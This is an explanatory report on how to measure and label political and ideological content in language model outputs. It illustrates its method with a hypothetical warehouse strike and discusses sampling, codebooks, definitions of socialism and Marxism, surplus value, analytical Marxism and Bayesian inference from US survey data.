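# How to characterise political and ideological content in language model outputs

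## From a model's output to a political label

People ask language models about taxes, elections, strikes and wars, and then describe the answers with words they already use for politicians and newspapers, such as left-wing, conservative, socialist, Marxist or neutral. Often they apply the word to the model itself, as in the 2026 reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had turned Marxist.

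Whether a political label fits a model's output depends on the question, the instructions that came with it, how the evaluator judged the answer, and what the evaluator considered neutral. In a hypothetical case, the packers at a warehouse have walked out over pay and the pace of work, and a user asks a chatbot for a short article about the strike.

### How a model comes to write about politics

A developer first trains the model to predict the next word of existing text. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random, but they improve over millions of sentences as the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions. The sentences come from public web pages, forums and blogs, and from partners,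 users and human trainers. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (a report on capabilities and safety) for its model Claude Opus 5 also lists text that other models generated. Writing on this scale almost certainly includes union newsletters, business columns, and work by both admirers and critics of Marx. A model with only this training can continue any of these, and the opening words largely determine which kind of text it produces.

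Further training turns the predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?* describes training with demonstrations, in which people show the kind of answer they want, and preference comparisons, in which they pick the best of several answers. Anthropic also has workers select preferred answers, and it trains its models toward the values in a public document, *Claude's Constitution*. Some of this training aims directly at politics. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists character traits that Anthropic rewards during training, including answering so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal".

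OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. Training may lag behind the written rules, teach something by accident, or fail to cover a situation that later comes up. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to behave differently in new cases. A published rule of neutrality is therefore good evidence of what the developer wants but weaker evidence of what the model does.

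A model responds to everything in the conversation, some of which the user may not see. A system prompt, for example, gives the model instructions before the conversation starts. Anthropic uses one on its own site to ask for even-handedness and finds that it can make a substantial difference, but businesses that build their own products on Claude need not keep to the same standard. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, gives an example in which a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model says no, and the user may never learn of the instruction. Developers can also insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. A screenshot of one question and one answer about the warehouse strike could leave out the text that made the answer partisan.

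The request matters at least as much. By default, OpenAI wants an objective treatment, so a question about raising taxes on the wealthy should get the case on each side. But the company also wants its models to argue nearly any position on request. "Taxes are bad. Change my mind" should produce a defence of taxes, and a user who asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader should get one that acknowledges the deaths of millions. By the same rule, a request for a picket-line leaflet about the warehouse should produce a one-sided leaflet, and its one-sidedness shows that the model followed the request.

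### One output is a single draw

An *output* is one text that a model produced in answer to one prompt. The same prompt can produce different texts, because the program usually samples each word from a probability distribution instead of always taking the most likely one. A setting called temperature affects how often it picks less likely words. One early word can change what follows. For example, an article that opens with the packers' rent will probably continue differently from one that opens with the company's delivery contracts.

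The remedy is to ask many times and count. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a paper on predicting votes with language models, has a simple notation for this, which carries over to the strike. Suppose that every article takes one side or the other. Ask for it $K$ times, and let $y_k$ be the side that article $k$ takes. The share that sides with the packers is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[y_k = \text{packers}],$$

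and the consistency of the model on this prompt is $c = \max(\hat{p},\, 1-\hat{p})$, which runs from 0.5 (an even split) to 1 (every article agrees). If seven articles out of nine side with the packers, both numbers are about 0.78. With a single article, $K = 1$, the share can only be 0 or 1 and the consistency is always 1. One output makes any model look perfectly consistent, including one that would split evenly over a hundred tries.

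Running the same prompt more times reduces the uncertainty at a known rate. If the true share is 70 percent, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 9 percentage points with 25 articles and about 2 with 400. But even 400 articles show only how the model responds to that prompt, not how it would respond to a different one.

### Five words for what a text or a model shows

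A *stance* is the position a text takes for or against one stated proposition. For example, an article that defends a walkout has a stance in favour of the proposition "the packers were right to walk out", while an article that only reports the dispute has no stance on it.

A *policy attitude* is approval or disapproval of a particular policy or institution. For example, an article about a warehouse strike may say that the law should protect all strikers from dismissal. A writer's policy attitude can differ from their view of a particular strike, since they may support the right to strike but think this strike is a mistake.

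*Political slant* is a systematic tilt toward one side across many outputs, so a single article cannot show it. Slant is relative to a stated baseline, the position treated as neutral. If 700 of 1,000 articles about the strike defend the packers, the model slants toward them compared with a baseline of an even split.

An *ideology* is a connected set of beliefs about how society works, what is wrong with it and what should be done. An article has ideological content if it presents the walkout as one case of a general pattern. It might argue, for example, that competition drives every employer to hold down pay, that this leaves workers without a fair share, and that they should therefore own the warehouse.

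*Adherence* means holding the distinctive claims of a theory and reasoning from them, not just sharing some of its policy conclusions. Two articles may both support the packers' strike, one because the building is dangerously hot and the other because all profit is unpaid labour. If the company installed cooling and doubled the pay, the first argument would lose most of its force, but a writer who reasons from the second would still consider the packers exploited. The articles' shared support for the original strike does not reveal this difference.

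### Using, quoting, explaining and endorsing

An article can contain a Marxist idea without adopting it. Philosophers distinguish using a word from mentioning it, and Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with the word "bananas" in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while a sentence about the number of letters in "bananas", or one reporting that Dan said "bananas", mentions it.

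For political text it helps to separate four cases:

- **Quoting:** "A placard at the gate read: profit is unpaid wages." The words belong to whoever painted the placard.
- **Explaining:** "Marx held that profit comes from labour the employer does not pay for, and some of the packers see the warehouse that way." The article sets out the idea and leaves its truth open.
- **Using:** "Class struggle came to the loading dock this week." The writer describes the event with a Marxist term, perhaps seriously, perhaps as a figure of speech.
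- **Endorsing:** "The packers are right that the company's profit is their unpaid labour." The text presents the idea as true.

Writers often quote a claim in order to rebut it. "The claim that profit is unpaid wages ignores what the company spent on the building" states the idea in full and rejects it, yet a program that counted Marxist phrases would give it the same score as an endorsement. Gligorić and colleagues add that informal writing often lacks the quotation marks that would show who is speaking, and that even speakers who are not quoting anyone do not always commit themselves to the truth of their words.

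Models often write what a user has requested. If the user asked for a union organiser's speech, an endorsement in it should be attributed to the organiser. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions", a term that the blogger thezvi, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, applies to playing devil's advocate or another character. A judge who sees the speech without the request cannot tell it from an unprompted opinion.

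### The steps from prompt to label

Six decisions lie between a request about the strike and a sentence such as "this model is Marxist".

The first is how to elicit the text. *Elicitation* covers the prompt, the answer format, the length limit and the context. A researcher who asks "Who is right, the packers or the company?" and permits only those two answers rules out the answer "it depends". A fifty-word limit leaves little room for whichever side the model presents second.

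Somebody then has to judge each text, ideally with a *codebook*, the written rules that tell a human or machine judge which category a piece of text belongs to. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a procedure for this from political science. Researchers start with the broad range of meanings a word can have, narrow it to an explicit definition, and only then write the rules, choose examples and counterexamples, and decide how to add up the results. For "Marxist", the definition might require that an article trace profit to unpaid labour. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often seem to skip the definition, so judges fall back on their own understandings of the word. One judge may label any praise of the union Marxist while another requires the theory of profit, and their disagreement about what Marxism is can look like careless labelling.

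Scoring turns the judgments into a number. Suppose that, of 200 articles, 120 favour the packers, 20 favour the company and 60 favour neither. The packers' share is 60 percent of all the articles, or 86 percent if the neutral ones are left out. If each article counts as +1 for the packers, −1 for the company or 0 for neither, the average is 0.5. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline.

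The label also depends on the baseline. Compared with an even split, 60 percent is a tilt toward the packers. But if 60 percent of newspaper articles about the strike also took the packers' side, the model would match the press. We can't tell from the 200 articles which comparison is right, and Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

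Someone then gives the score a political label. "Sympathetic to the strikers" restates the score. "Left-wing" adds the assumption that sympathy for strikers belongs to the left, which is often reasonable but depends on the country and the strike. "Marxist" adds a theory that the judges never looked for. A measure is *valid* if it captures what it is named after, so a score for sympathy with strikers would not be a valid measure of Marxism even if every judge had counted perfectly.

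The last step is to attribute the result to the model, usually without stating the conditions under which it was obtained. Wallach and colleagues ask which population of outputs a result is about: all possible outputs, those from typical use, or those that hostile users provoke. A sample of two hundred picket-line leaflets can support a claim about the model's picket-line leaflets, but the claim that "the model sides with strikers" needs a sample of the ways people actually bring up strikes.

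### Five claims of rising strength

People who call a model Marxist may mean any of several things. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) provides a template that helps to separate them, in which a measurement gives the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Both the concept and the population change as the claim about the model gets stronger.

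1. *This text contains a Marxist phrase.* The article on the strike includes "surplus value", Marx's term for what workers produce beyond the value of their wages. A search function can confirm it. The phrase may stand in a quotation or a rebuttal, and any model that learned from a mass of human writing has the words available.
2. *This text argues a Marxist position.* This adds content and endorsement within the text: the article maintains that the company's profit is the packers' unpaid labour and reasons from there. A reader has to judge it with a definition in hand. It is still a claim about one article, possibly one that the user ordered.
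3. *This model tends to argue that position under these prompts.* Now the subject is a frequency, so the evidence has to include repeated runs, a count of the articles that do not argue it, and the full instructions. If 150 of 200 neutral requests for a strike report produce the argument, that is a finding about the model in that setting, and a surprising one.
4. *It does so across contexts.* The tendency has to survive other wordings, other formats, other system prompts, and subjects far from warehouses, such as rents or farm prices. Long conversations count too, and they are awkward to sample. A researcher cannot simply replay old users' messages to a new model, as Wallach and colleagues point out, because what those users typed depended on the answers they had already received.
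5. *The model adheres to Marxism.* This is a claim about what produces the outputs. It says that the model holds the theory's distinctive claims and reasons from them, so that its verdict on a new case follows from the theory.

Counting more articles may show that a model sounds Marxist in many contexts, but it does not by itself show that the model adheres to Marxism. Training might have rewarded a style of argument that sounds Marxist on every subject in the sample but fails on the case of the well-paid, air-conditioned warehouse. A model could also in principle reason from the theory and never show it, because every system prompt it receives requires neutral reports. To test adherence, a researcher needs cases where Marxism and ordinary sympathy for workers lead to different answers, and an account of what it means for a model to hold a claim.

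## What makes a text socialist or Marxist

Marxism and ordinary sympathy for workers lead to different answers only where Marxists make claims that a sympathetic outsider need not accept. A reader has to know those claims to recognise where the two differ in an article about the warehouse strike. This section begins with socialism because it is the wider term. Nearly all Marxists are socialists, but many socialists have rejected Marx's ideas.

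### Socialism and the control of production

A 1924 dictionary of socialism gave forty definitions of the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socialism* starts by contrasting it with capitalism. In a capitalist economy, private owners control most of the means of production (the land, buildings, machines and materials used to make goods and services), workers legally own their capacity to work, and markets determine most of what is made. In a socialist economy, "the bulk of the means of production is under social, democratic control". Socialists disagree about the other features, including whether to keep markets.

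The test under this definition is whether the text advocates taking most productive property out of private hands. A call for higher pay at the warehouse or higher taxes on its shareholders fails the test. A proposal that the packers run the warehouse as a cooperative comes closer, but a cooperative can operate in a capitalist economy, as the Mondragón Corporation in Spain does with over 70,000 worker-owners. To pass the test, the article would have to advocate something similar for firms in general.

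Socialists who pass the test still differ over who should run the place.

| Variety | Who would control the warehouse | What would decide how much it ships |
|---|---|---|
| State socialism | A public agency that answers to voters | A central plan, passed down to each workplace |
| Market socialism | In one version, the packers, who lease it from the state | Sales to customers, with public banks steering investment |
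| Democratic planning | A council of the packers | Rounds of negotiation between workers' and consumers' councils |
| Libertarian socialism | The packers' own association or union, with no state above it | Agreements with other associations |

The rows overlap. People who call themselves democratic socialists usually want to reach socialism through elections and extend voting into the workplace, and they may favour markets or planning. Libertarian socialists, who include many anarchists, distrust the state as free-market libertarians do, but reject private ownership of industry. Some of them, the syndicalists, want unions to take over production, not just bargain over pay.

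The label "socialist" is hardest to apply to texts about state ownership. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes an economy as statist, not socialist, if it is run by a state that its people do not control, but many of the Soviet Union's admirers and enemies called it socialist. *Issue Orientation* (Janda, 1980) scored political parties on government ownership regardless of whether the government was democratic, and scored redistribution and social welfare on separate scales. An article praising Soviet planning therefore counts as socialist if state ownership is enough, but not if the people must also control the state. Evaluators have to choose between these definitions before they read the article.

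The institutions a text supports are a better guide to whether it is socialist than the values it appeals to. Socialists appeal to equality, freedom, democracy, solidarity and the chance to develop one's abilities at work, but so do many people who are content with private ownership. Praise for the packers' solidarity, for example, is little evidence of a view on who should own the building they work in.

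### What Marxists add

In 1906 the German Marxist Karl Kautsky answered anarchists who accused Marx of copying the *Communist Manifesto* from the French socialist Victor Considérant. According to the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung's *Communist Manifesto* (2022), Kautsky replied that the two works shared only ideas characteristic of socialism, and were opposed on every point that divided socialist currents. A reader can sort the contents of a model's article in the same way, separating general socialist ideas from the four claims that have traditionally set Marxists apart.

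**Class.** Marxists define class by a person's relation to the means of production. Capitalists own them, and workers, who don't, have to sell their capacity to work to someone who does. Income and education don't determine class, so a packer and a well-paid programmer may belong to the same class, while a shopkeeper who earns less than either belongs to another. Marxists also see the relation between classes as one of conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analytical Marxism* (2022) gives the example of feudalism, where Marxists hold that lords are rich because they take what the serfs produce, rather than just that lords are rich and serfs poor. An article that uses "working class" to mean people on low pay is using the term without its Marxist meaning.

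**Exploitation.** Marx's claim that profit comes from unpaid labour needs arithmetic and gets its own section below.

**Historical materialism.** Marx explained major historical changes by changes in how people produce things. In the philosopher G. A. Cohen's reconstruction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Marx* (2003) follows, the productive forces (tools, materials, skill and knowledge) tend to grow over time. Their level explains the economic structure, meaning who has power over production, and that structure explains the law and politics. When the structure starts to hold back further growth, a revolution replaces it. A writer who blames a strike on a manager's greed is not giving this kind of explanation.

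**Class struggle.** The *Manifesto* describes all recorded history as "the history of class struggles" and the workers' victory as inevitable. On this view, workers end capitalism by organising and overthrowing it, and strikes matter partly because they prepare workers to do so.

Marx's confidence in this process also made him wary of moral arguments. Other socialists of his time appealed to justice to bring about a better society, which Marx thought was a step backwards. He never directly called capitalism unjust, and scholars still disagree about why, since he also wrote of "robbery" and "embezzlement". Allen Wood argues that Marx did not think capitalism was unjust, because he held that standards of justice belong to an economic system and cannot be used to condemn it from outside. Ziyad Husami replies that the workers within a system can have their own standards, and that Marx judged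 capitalism by those. Cohen suggests that Marx did believe capitalism was unjust but did not realise that he believed it. On any of these readings, condemning the warehouse's profits as unfair does not make an article more Marxist, and may bring it closer to the socialists Marx was arguing with.

### Surplus value in a working day

Marx wanted to know how employers as a whole could make a profit if everything sold for what it was worth. He began from the labour theory of value, which holds that a good's value depends on the labour time needed to produce it at the average skill and intensity of the day. A worker's capacity to work is also for sale, and its value is the labour time needed to produce what the worker needs to live.

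Suppose that a packer works eight hours, that a day's necessities take four hours to produce, and that an hour of average labour creates $30 of value. The packer's daily wage, which Marx called variable capital, is then $v = 4 \times 30 = 120$ dollars. But the day's work creates $8 \times 30 = 240$ dollars of new value. The difference is the surplus value, $s = 240 - 120 = 120$ dollars, and it goes to the company. If the packer also uses up $200 of boxes, electricity and machinery (constant capital, $c$), those costs pass into the product without adding anything, and the day's output is worth

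$$c + v + s = 200 + 120 + 120 = 440 \text{ dollars.}$$

The rate of exploitation, $e = s/v$, is 100 percent here, which means the packer works one hour for the company for every hour that covers the wage. The rate of profit is the surplus divided by everything the company spent, $r = s/(c+v) = 120/320$, or 37.5 percent.

Nobody has cheated in this example. The company paid the full value of what it bought, and Marx wrote in *Capital* that the bargain was "by no means an injury to the seller". An article about unpaid overtime or stolen tips therefore describes a different wrong. A successful strike does not end exploitation either. If the packers win a wage of $180, the surplus falls to $60 and each still works two hours a day for the company. Exploitation would end only at a wage of $240, which would leave no profit.

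Marx drew a prediction from the same quantities. Dividing the top and bottom of the profit rate by $v$ gives

$$r = \frac{e}{c/v + 1},$$

so if companies spend more and more on machines relative to wages while exploitation stays the same, the rate of profit falls. With $680 of machinery and materials per packer instead of $200, it drops from 37.5 to 15 percent. Marx expected this tendency to help bring capitalism down.

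The formula also implies that industries using a lot of labour and few machines have higher profit rates, but they do not. Marx saw this problem and argued in the manuscripts for the third volume of *Capital* that prices depart systematically from values, but his mathematics did not work. Although later economists found better methods, the theory loses much of its appeal as an explanation of prices if prices follow labour time only indirectly. Defenders answer that Marx was trying to explain something that underlies prices.

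### Marxists who gave up parts of Marxism

From the late 1970s, a group of academics used the methods of modern philosophy and economics to test how much of Marx's thought could be defended. They called the result analytical Marxism. The group's best-known members were Cohen, the economist John Roemer, the social theorist Jon Elster and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright.

Analytical Marxists rejected the labour theory of value early on. Economists had proved that, in a wide range of models, profits are positive exactly when workers put in more labour than their wages buy back. This theorem doesn't establish that exploitation explains profit, though it seemed to, because Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, points out that the same is true of oil. Profits are positive exactly when producing a barrel of oil takes less than a barrel of oil, directly and indirectly. Any reason for giving labour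 special attention must therefore come from outside the mathematics.

Cohen thought that Marxists had never needed the labour theory of value to call capitalism exploitative. In what he called the Plain Argument, workers create a product that has value, and the capitalist takes part of that value. Workers therefore receive less than the value of what they make, which is why Marxists say that capitalists exploit them. The argument does not depend on labour time determining prices. However, taking part of the product is not wrong in itself, and the analytical Marxists disagreed about what would make it wrong.

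Roemer argued that the wrong lies in unequal ownership, and built a model of a small economy to show how much such inequality explains. In it, a thousand people each want one unit of corn a week for as little work as possible. They can grow one unit on a farm with three days' labour, or use a factory to turn one unit of seed corn into two units of corn with one day's labour. If everyone starts with half a unit of seed, each person works only for themselves, spending half a day in the factory and a day and a half on the farm, and ends the week with one unit to eat and the seed replaced.

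If five people now own all 500 units of seed, the other 995 can work three days on the farm or take a factory job. Roemer assumes competition sets the wage at one unit for two and a half days' work. Each owner plants 100 units and harvests 200, sets aside 100 to replace the seed, pays 40 in wages and keeps 60 without working. Technology and tastes are the same as before. Roemer also proved that the pattern of exploitation would not change if the five lent out their seed at interest instead of hiring anyone, so exploitation does not require a boss giving orders.

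In another of Roemer's examples, exploitation seems harmless. Adam and Karl start with equal seed. In the first week Adam works five days and saves, while Karl works two. After that Karl borrows Adam's seed, still works two days a week, and pays enough interest for Adam never to work again. Adam lives on Karl's labour, but both chose this arrangement and neither would be better off without it. Roemer concluded that Marxists should stop counting labour and object directly to the unjust distribution of property. Vrousalis, in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, thinks this misses what is wrong with exploitation, which he defines as dominating someone in order to enrich oneself. On this definition, if a hiker carelessly falls into a pit and a passer-by will rescue her only if she signs a sweatshop contract, he exploits her, even if they were equally wealthy beforehand.

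The theory of history was not common ground either. Cohen defended it by comparing it with biology. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, and he argued that societies likewise have the property relations they do because those relations help production to grow. Elster objected that biologists can name the mechanism, natural selection, and Marxists have no equivalent. The historian Robert Brenner reversed Cohen's order of explanation, arguing that property relations have to change before production can grow. On the overthrow of capitalism, the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that the costs of getting to socialism might exceed the benefits for workers in rich countries, who could reasonably settle for a share of profits and continued investment.

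Some other Marxists saw this as desertion. A critic in Platypus (2023), the publication of a left-wing discussion group, accuses the school of turning away from class analysis, the labour theory of value and "other foundations of Marxism". In *Can Marxism be rescued?*, a review of the debate in the London Review of Books, Alan Ryan noted that Roemer's essay on exploitation drew on the liberals John Stuart Mill and John Rawls as much as on Marx. Roemer asked why such work should be called Marxist and answered, "I am not sure that it should". By 2020 he had mostly stopped calling himself a Marxist.

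A text therefore does not need to make all four traditional claims to count as Marxist. That test would exclude Cohen, who rejected the labour theory of value but wrote the best-known modern defence of Marx's theory of history. Requiring only one claim would be too lax, since some people who reject Marxism also believe that classes have conflicting interests. A reader can instead record which of the claims an article makes and whether its conclusions depend on them. An article that traces the owners' income to their control of the warehouse, treats this as a conflict between classes, and supports the strike for that reason can reasonably be called Marxist even if it never mentions value. Using words such as "bourgeois" and "proletarian" in an article that only asks for better ventilation does not make it Marxist.

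### Core and peripheral concepts

In *Ideologies and Political Theory* (1996), the political theorist Michael Freeden gives a general account of how views can belong to one family without sharing a fixed list of doctrines. He describes an ideology as an arrangement of political concepts. Core concepts appear in all its known versions, and the ideology would be unrecognisable without them. Adjacent concepts make the meaning of the core ones more specific. Peripheral concepts and particular policies connect the arrangement to a time and place, and they can be added or dropped.

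Liberty is at the core of liberalism, while Freeden's core for socialism includes equality, human welfare and the idea that people's relationships make them who they are. Socialists also talk about liberty and liberals about equality, but the two ideologies place these concepts differently. Most political words have several defensible meanings, and an ideology gives a word one of them by placing it beside other words, a process Freeden calls decontestation. In a text about a warehouse, for example, freedom placed next to private property tends to mean that nobody interferes with the owners, while freedom placed next to equality tends to mean that the packers can afford to turn down a bad job.

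Freeden's method is useful for reading model outputs because it shows where policies sit within an ideology. Support for a union is usually peripheral, and ideologies with quite different cores can share it. But Freeden gives no rule for how much of the core a text must show, so two careful readers may still disagree. His method also needs enough text to show which ideas govern the others. A fifty-word answer that backs the packers may contain only peripheral ideas.

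### Other reasons to support a union

*Social democrats* now generally accept private ownership and use the state to limit the harm it does, through social insurance, public services and collective bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this strategy "taming capitalism". In the nineteenth century, parties that called themselves social democratic treated the *Manifesto* as a founding document, so an article written in the style of 1890 may use the term quite differently from one about present-day Denmark. Some socialists also support the welfare state as a step towards socialism, so praise for it may not show whether a text is socialist or social democratic.

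*Trade unionism* can be a complete position by itself, namely that workers get better terms when they bargain together, whoever owns the firm. Marxists have often complained about this. Lenin argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves would develop only trade-union consciousness, by which he meant the conviction that they should form unions, fight their employers and press the government for labour laws. He thought socialist theory had to reach them from outside.

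*Rawlsian liberals* are named after John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they would protect basic liberties, demand fair equality of opportunity and allow economic inequalities only where these benefited the worst off. Rawls considered welfare-state capitalism inadequate, though many readers assumed that his principles led to a generous welfare state. He favoured either private ownership spread widely among citizens or a liberal democratic socialism with public ownership of most productive property. His work shows that a writer can accept socialist institutions without holding any Marxist premises.

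*Catholic social teaching* on labour dates from *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's 1891 encyclical. Leo backed workers' associations and held that wages must be enough to support a frugal and well-behaved worker. He also defended private property as a natural right, rejected socialism outright and called it a great mistake to think the classes are naturally hostile to each other. His remedy was for more workers to become property owners.

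Four invented passages, all in favour of a union at the warehouse, show how these differences appear on the page.

> The building gets to 38 degrees by noon. The case for voting yes is that the supervisor sent one packer home when she complained, but the company bought fans when sixty did.

This passage makes the basic trade unionist's point that workers have more bargaining power in numbers. It expresses no theory of society, so a Marxist or a conservative who works there could have written it.

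> Someone who does a full week's honest work should earn enough to support a family, and an employer who pays less has failed in a duty. Capital and labour need each other, and a good union reminds both sides of that.

Here the reasons match Catholic social teaching: mutual duties, a family wage, and classes that ought to live in harmony. The text doesn't mention religion, so it is safer to say that it expresses this outlook than that its author is Catholic. Its view that classes ought to live in harmony contradicts Marx on a central point, although a hurried judge might classify the text as far left because it mentions "capital and labour".

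> If you had to write the rules for pay before you knew whether you would be born to a packer or a shareholder, you would not leave pay to whoever can go longest without income. You would protect the union, and tax large inheritances so that ownership did not stay in a few families.

This is a short version of Rawls's argument. Its inheritance tax would affect the ownership of property more than anything in the passage about the fans. If the last sentence were replaced with a call for public ownership of most large firms, the text would become socialist, though its reasoning would still be liberal.

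> The packers have nothing to sell but their time, and the owners can live on what that time produces because they own the building. A raise shortens the part of the day that goes to the owners but does not abolish it. The union is where packers learn to act as a class, and one day a class that can run the warehouses will not need owners.

Only this passage is Marxist. It defines the two sides by what they own, locates exploitation in the ordinary working day, and presents class struggle as the way to end it. It does not depend on the labour theory of value or a general theory of history, so Cohen's Plain Argument would support it. It does not use the words "Marx", "capitalism" or "surplus value", so a search for Marxist vocabulary would probably miss it.

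### When "ideology" is an accusation

This report has so far used "ideology" as a neutral term that covers Catholic social teaching as much as Marxism, but Marx mostly used the word as a criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no sustained discussion of ideology in his writings, but it is clear enough that ideological beliefs, in his sense, are widespread, usually false or misleading, and useful to the economically dominant class. Their usefulness to that class helps explain why they last.

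"A fair day's pay for a fair day's work" is a good candidate for an ideological belief. It describes the wage as an even exchange, which Marx considers accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out the hours the worker puts in after producing the value of the wage. Other ideological beliefs present the interests of owners as everyone's interests, or a temporary arrangement as a fact of nature. Marx suggested that such beliefs could spread because, for example, rich people own the press and people in a flawed society want stories that justify it or console them. Elster objects that this is not enough to explain why the ruling ideas should be those of the ruling class.

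Language models look like an obvious case for this theory, since rich companies build them from a society's writing. Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, argues that most large models express what Marxists call the dominant ideology, and that this is why they seem neutral to so many users. The article also notes that public complaints about political bias in models had come from critics on the right who found them too progressive.

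Both complaints can be about the same words. Suppose a model, asked about the strike, writes: "The company and the union should return to the table and agree on a fair wage." A Marxist critic sees this as liberal because it assumes private ownership and wage labour and presents compromise as the most anyone could reasonably aim for. A conservative critic sees it as left-wing because it treats the union as a rightful party to the decision and implies that the present wage is unfair. They agree about what the sentence contains, but the Marxist compares it with the abolition of wage labour, and the conservative compares it with an owner's freedom to hire on whatever terms people will accept.

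The evidence for the dominant-ideology argument is weak. Kronlund-Drouault infers the content of the models largely from the interests of the companies that make them, and concedes that this does not explain political conflicts over gender. The experiments instead test how further training changes a model's word associations. After further training on Trotskyist texts, GPT-2, a small and old model, represented "fascism" and "capitalism" as much closer in meaning (the distance fell from 2,199 to 385) and "communism" and "authoritarianism" as further apart (the distance rose from 1,523 to 5,345). Kronlund-Drouault describes these word pairs as cherry-picked. At most, the results show that political text can change a model's associations, which would be true whether or not companies used this to protect their interests.

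The argument also risks being impossible to disprove. If a neutral answer shows the dominant ideology at work and a progressive one shows a company protecting its image, no output could count against it. Marx's examples suggest a narrower claim that could turn out false. Researchers could ask a model many ordinary questions about pay, rent and strikes, and count how often it presents private ownership as natural, or an owner's interest as the general interest, when the question didn't call for it.

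## What support for unions or redistribution shows

A writer can back the warehouse union as a trade unionist, a Catholic, a liberal or a Marxist. A reader who knows only that a text backs the union has to guess the writer's outlook, and should consider how common each outlook is. The reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how much the text's support for the union should change that guess.

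### What approval of unions adds

Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a writer is a Marxist, and $E$ the evidence, here that the writer approves of unions. In its odds form the rule is

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(\text{not }M\mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid \text{not }M)}.$$

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 2 percent chance is odds of 2 to 98. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how often Marxists would show the evidence divided by how often everyone else would. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

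Gallup's *Record-High 47% Want Unions to Have More Influence* put Americans' approval of unions at 71 percent in August 2026. The share of Marxists has to be an assumption. A 2006 survey by Neil Gross and Solon Simmons, which Econlib summarises, found that 3 percent of US professors, and about 18 percent of social scientists, called themselves Marxists. Professors are an unusual group, so suppose that the figure for the public is 2 percent, and that every one of these Marxists approves of unions. Non-Marxists must then approve at a rate of $(0.71-0.02)/0.98$, or about 70 percent, and the odds become

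$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{1}{0.704}\approx 0.029.$$

Learning that someone approves of unions therefore raises the probability that they are a Marxist from 2 percent to 2.8 percent. The evidence is no stronger in a group with more Marxists. If non-Marxist social scientists approve of unions at the public's rate, the same approval raises the probability for a social scientist from 18 percent to 24 percent.

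A June 2026 poll found that 8 percent of Americans would describe themselves as socialists (YouGov, 2026). Of those socialists, 90 percent would replace private health insurance with a national plan, compared with 52 percent of all Americans. Out of 1,000 Americans, then, 520 would support the plan, but only 72 of those supporters (14 percent) would call themselves socialists.

The theory of surplus value is much better evidence of Marxism, because few non-Marxists accept it. Suppose that 80 percent of Marxists accept it (the analytical Marxists would not) and 2 percent of non-Marxists do. The likelihood ratio is then 40, and the probability of Marxism rises from 2 to 45 percent. It is still below half because non-Marxists are so numerous that the 2 percent who accept the theory outnumber the Marxists who do. If only 1 percent of non-Marxists accept it, the probability is 62 percent.

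These results depend on the judge being able to tell the theory of surplus value from a looser complaint about exploitation. When people described the drawbacks of capitalism in their own words for Gallup's *How Americans View Capitalism, Socialism and Free Enterprise*, 12 percent said that it exploits workers or consumers, and 17 percent said the same of free enterprise. If a judge counts any such complaint as the theory, and 12 percent of non-Marxists would make one, the likelihood ratio falls from 40 to under 7 and the probability falls from 45 percent to 12 percent.

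The 2 percent starting point does not apply to language models, since nobody knows what share of them reason from Marxism, if any do. The likelihood ratio still matters, but a user's request can bring it to 1, which makes the output no evidence either way. For example, a model asked for a pro-union leaflet would write it whether or not it reasons from Marxism.

### What Americans support

Support for unions is widespread partly because respondents only have to say whether they approve of them. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone, "Do you approve or disapprove of labor unions?" Approval was 75 percent in 1953, during the Cold War, and fell to a low of 48 percent in 2009.

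Two other surveys asked about the economic system as a whole. Gallup's *Image of Capitalism Slips to 54% in U.S.* reports ratings from August 2025, and *Competing Visions of Prosperity* (Goldberg, Owens and Woodworth, 2026) reports a survey of 1,533 adults from December 2025.

| Percent who | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of labour unions | 71 | 89 | 52 | Gallup, August 2026 |
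| Want unions to have more influence | 47 | 73 | 19 | Gallup, August 2026 |
| Would replace private health insurance with a national plan | 52 | 73 | 30 | YouGov, June 2026 |
| Say a market economy has a positive effect on society | 71 | 63 | 82 | Goldberg and colleagues, December 2025 |
| View capitalism positively | 54 | 42 | 74 | Gallup, August 2025 |
| View socialism positively | 39 | 66 | 14 | Gallup, August 2025 |

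A majority of Republicans approve of unions, but 49 percent want unions to have less influence. For some, approval may mean little more than accepting that unions should exist. Among Democrats, 66 percent view socialism positively and 63 percent think a market economy is good for society. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 29 percent of Democrats hold both views.

Redistribution through public services has similar support. YouGov found that 55 percent of respondents supported free college tuition and 57 percent supported government-built public housing. Among conservatives, 30 percent supported the national health plan.

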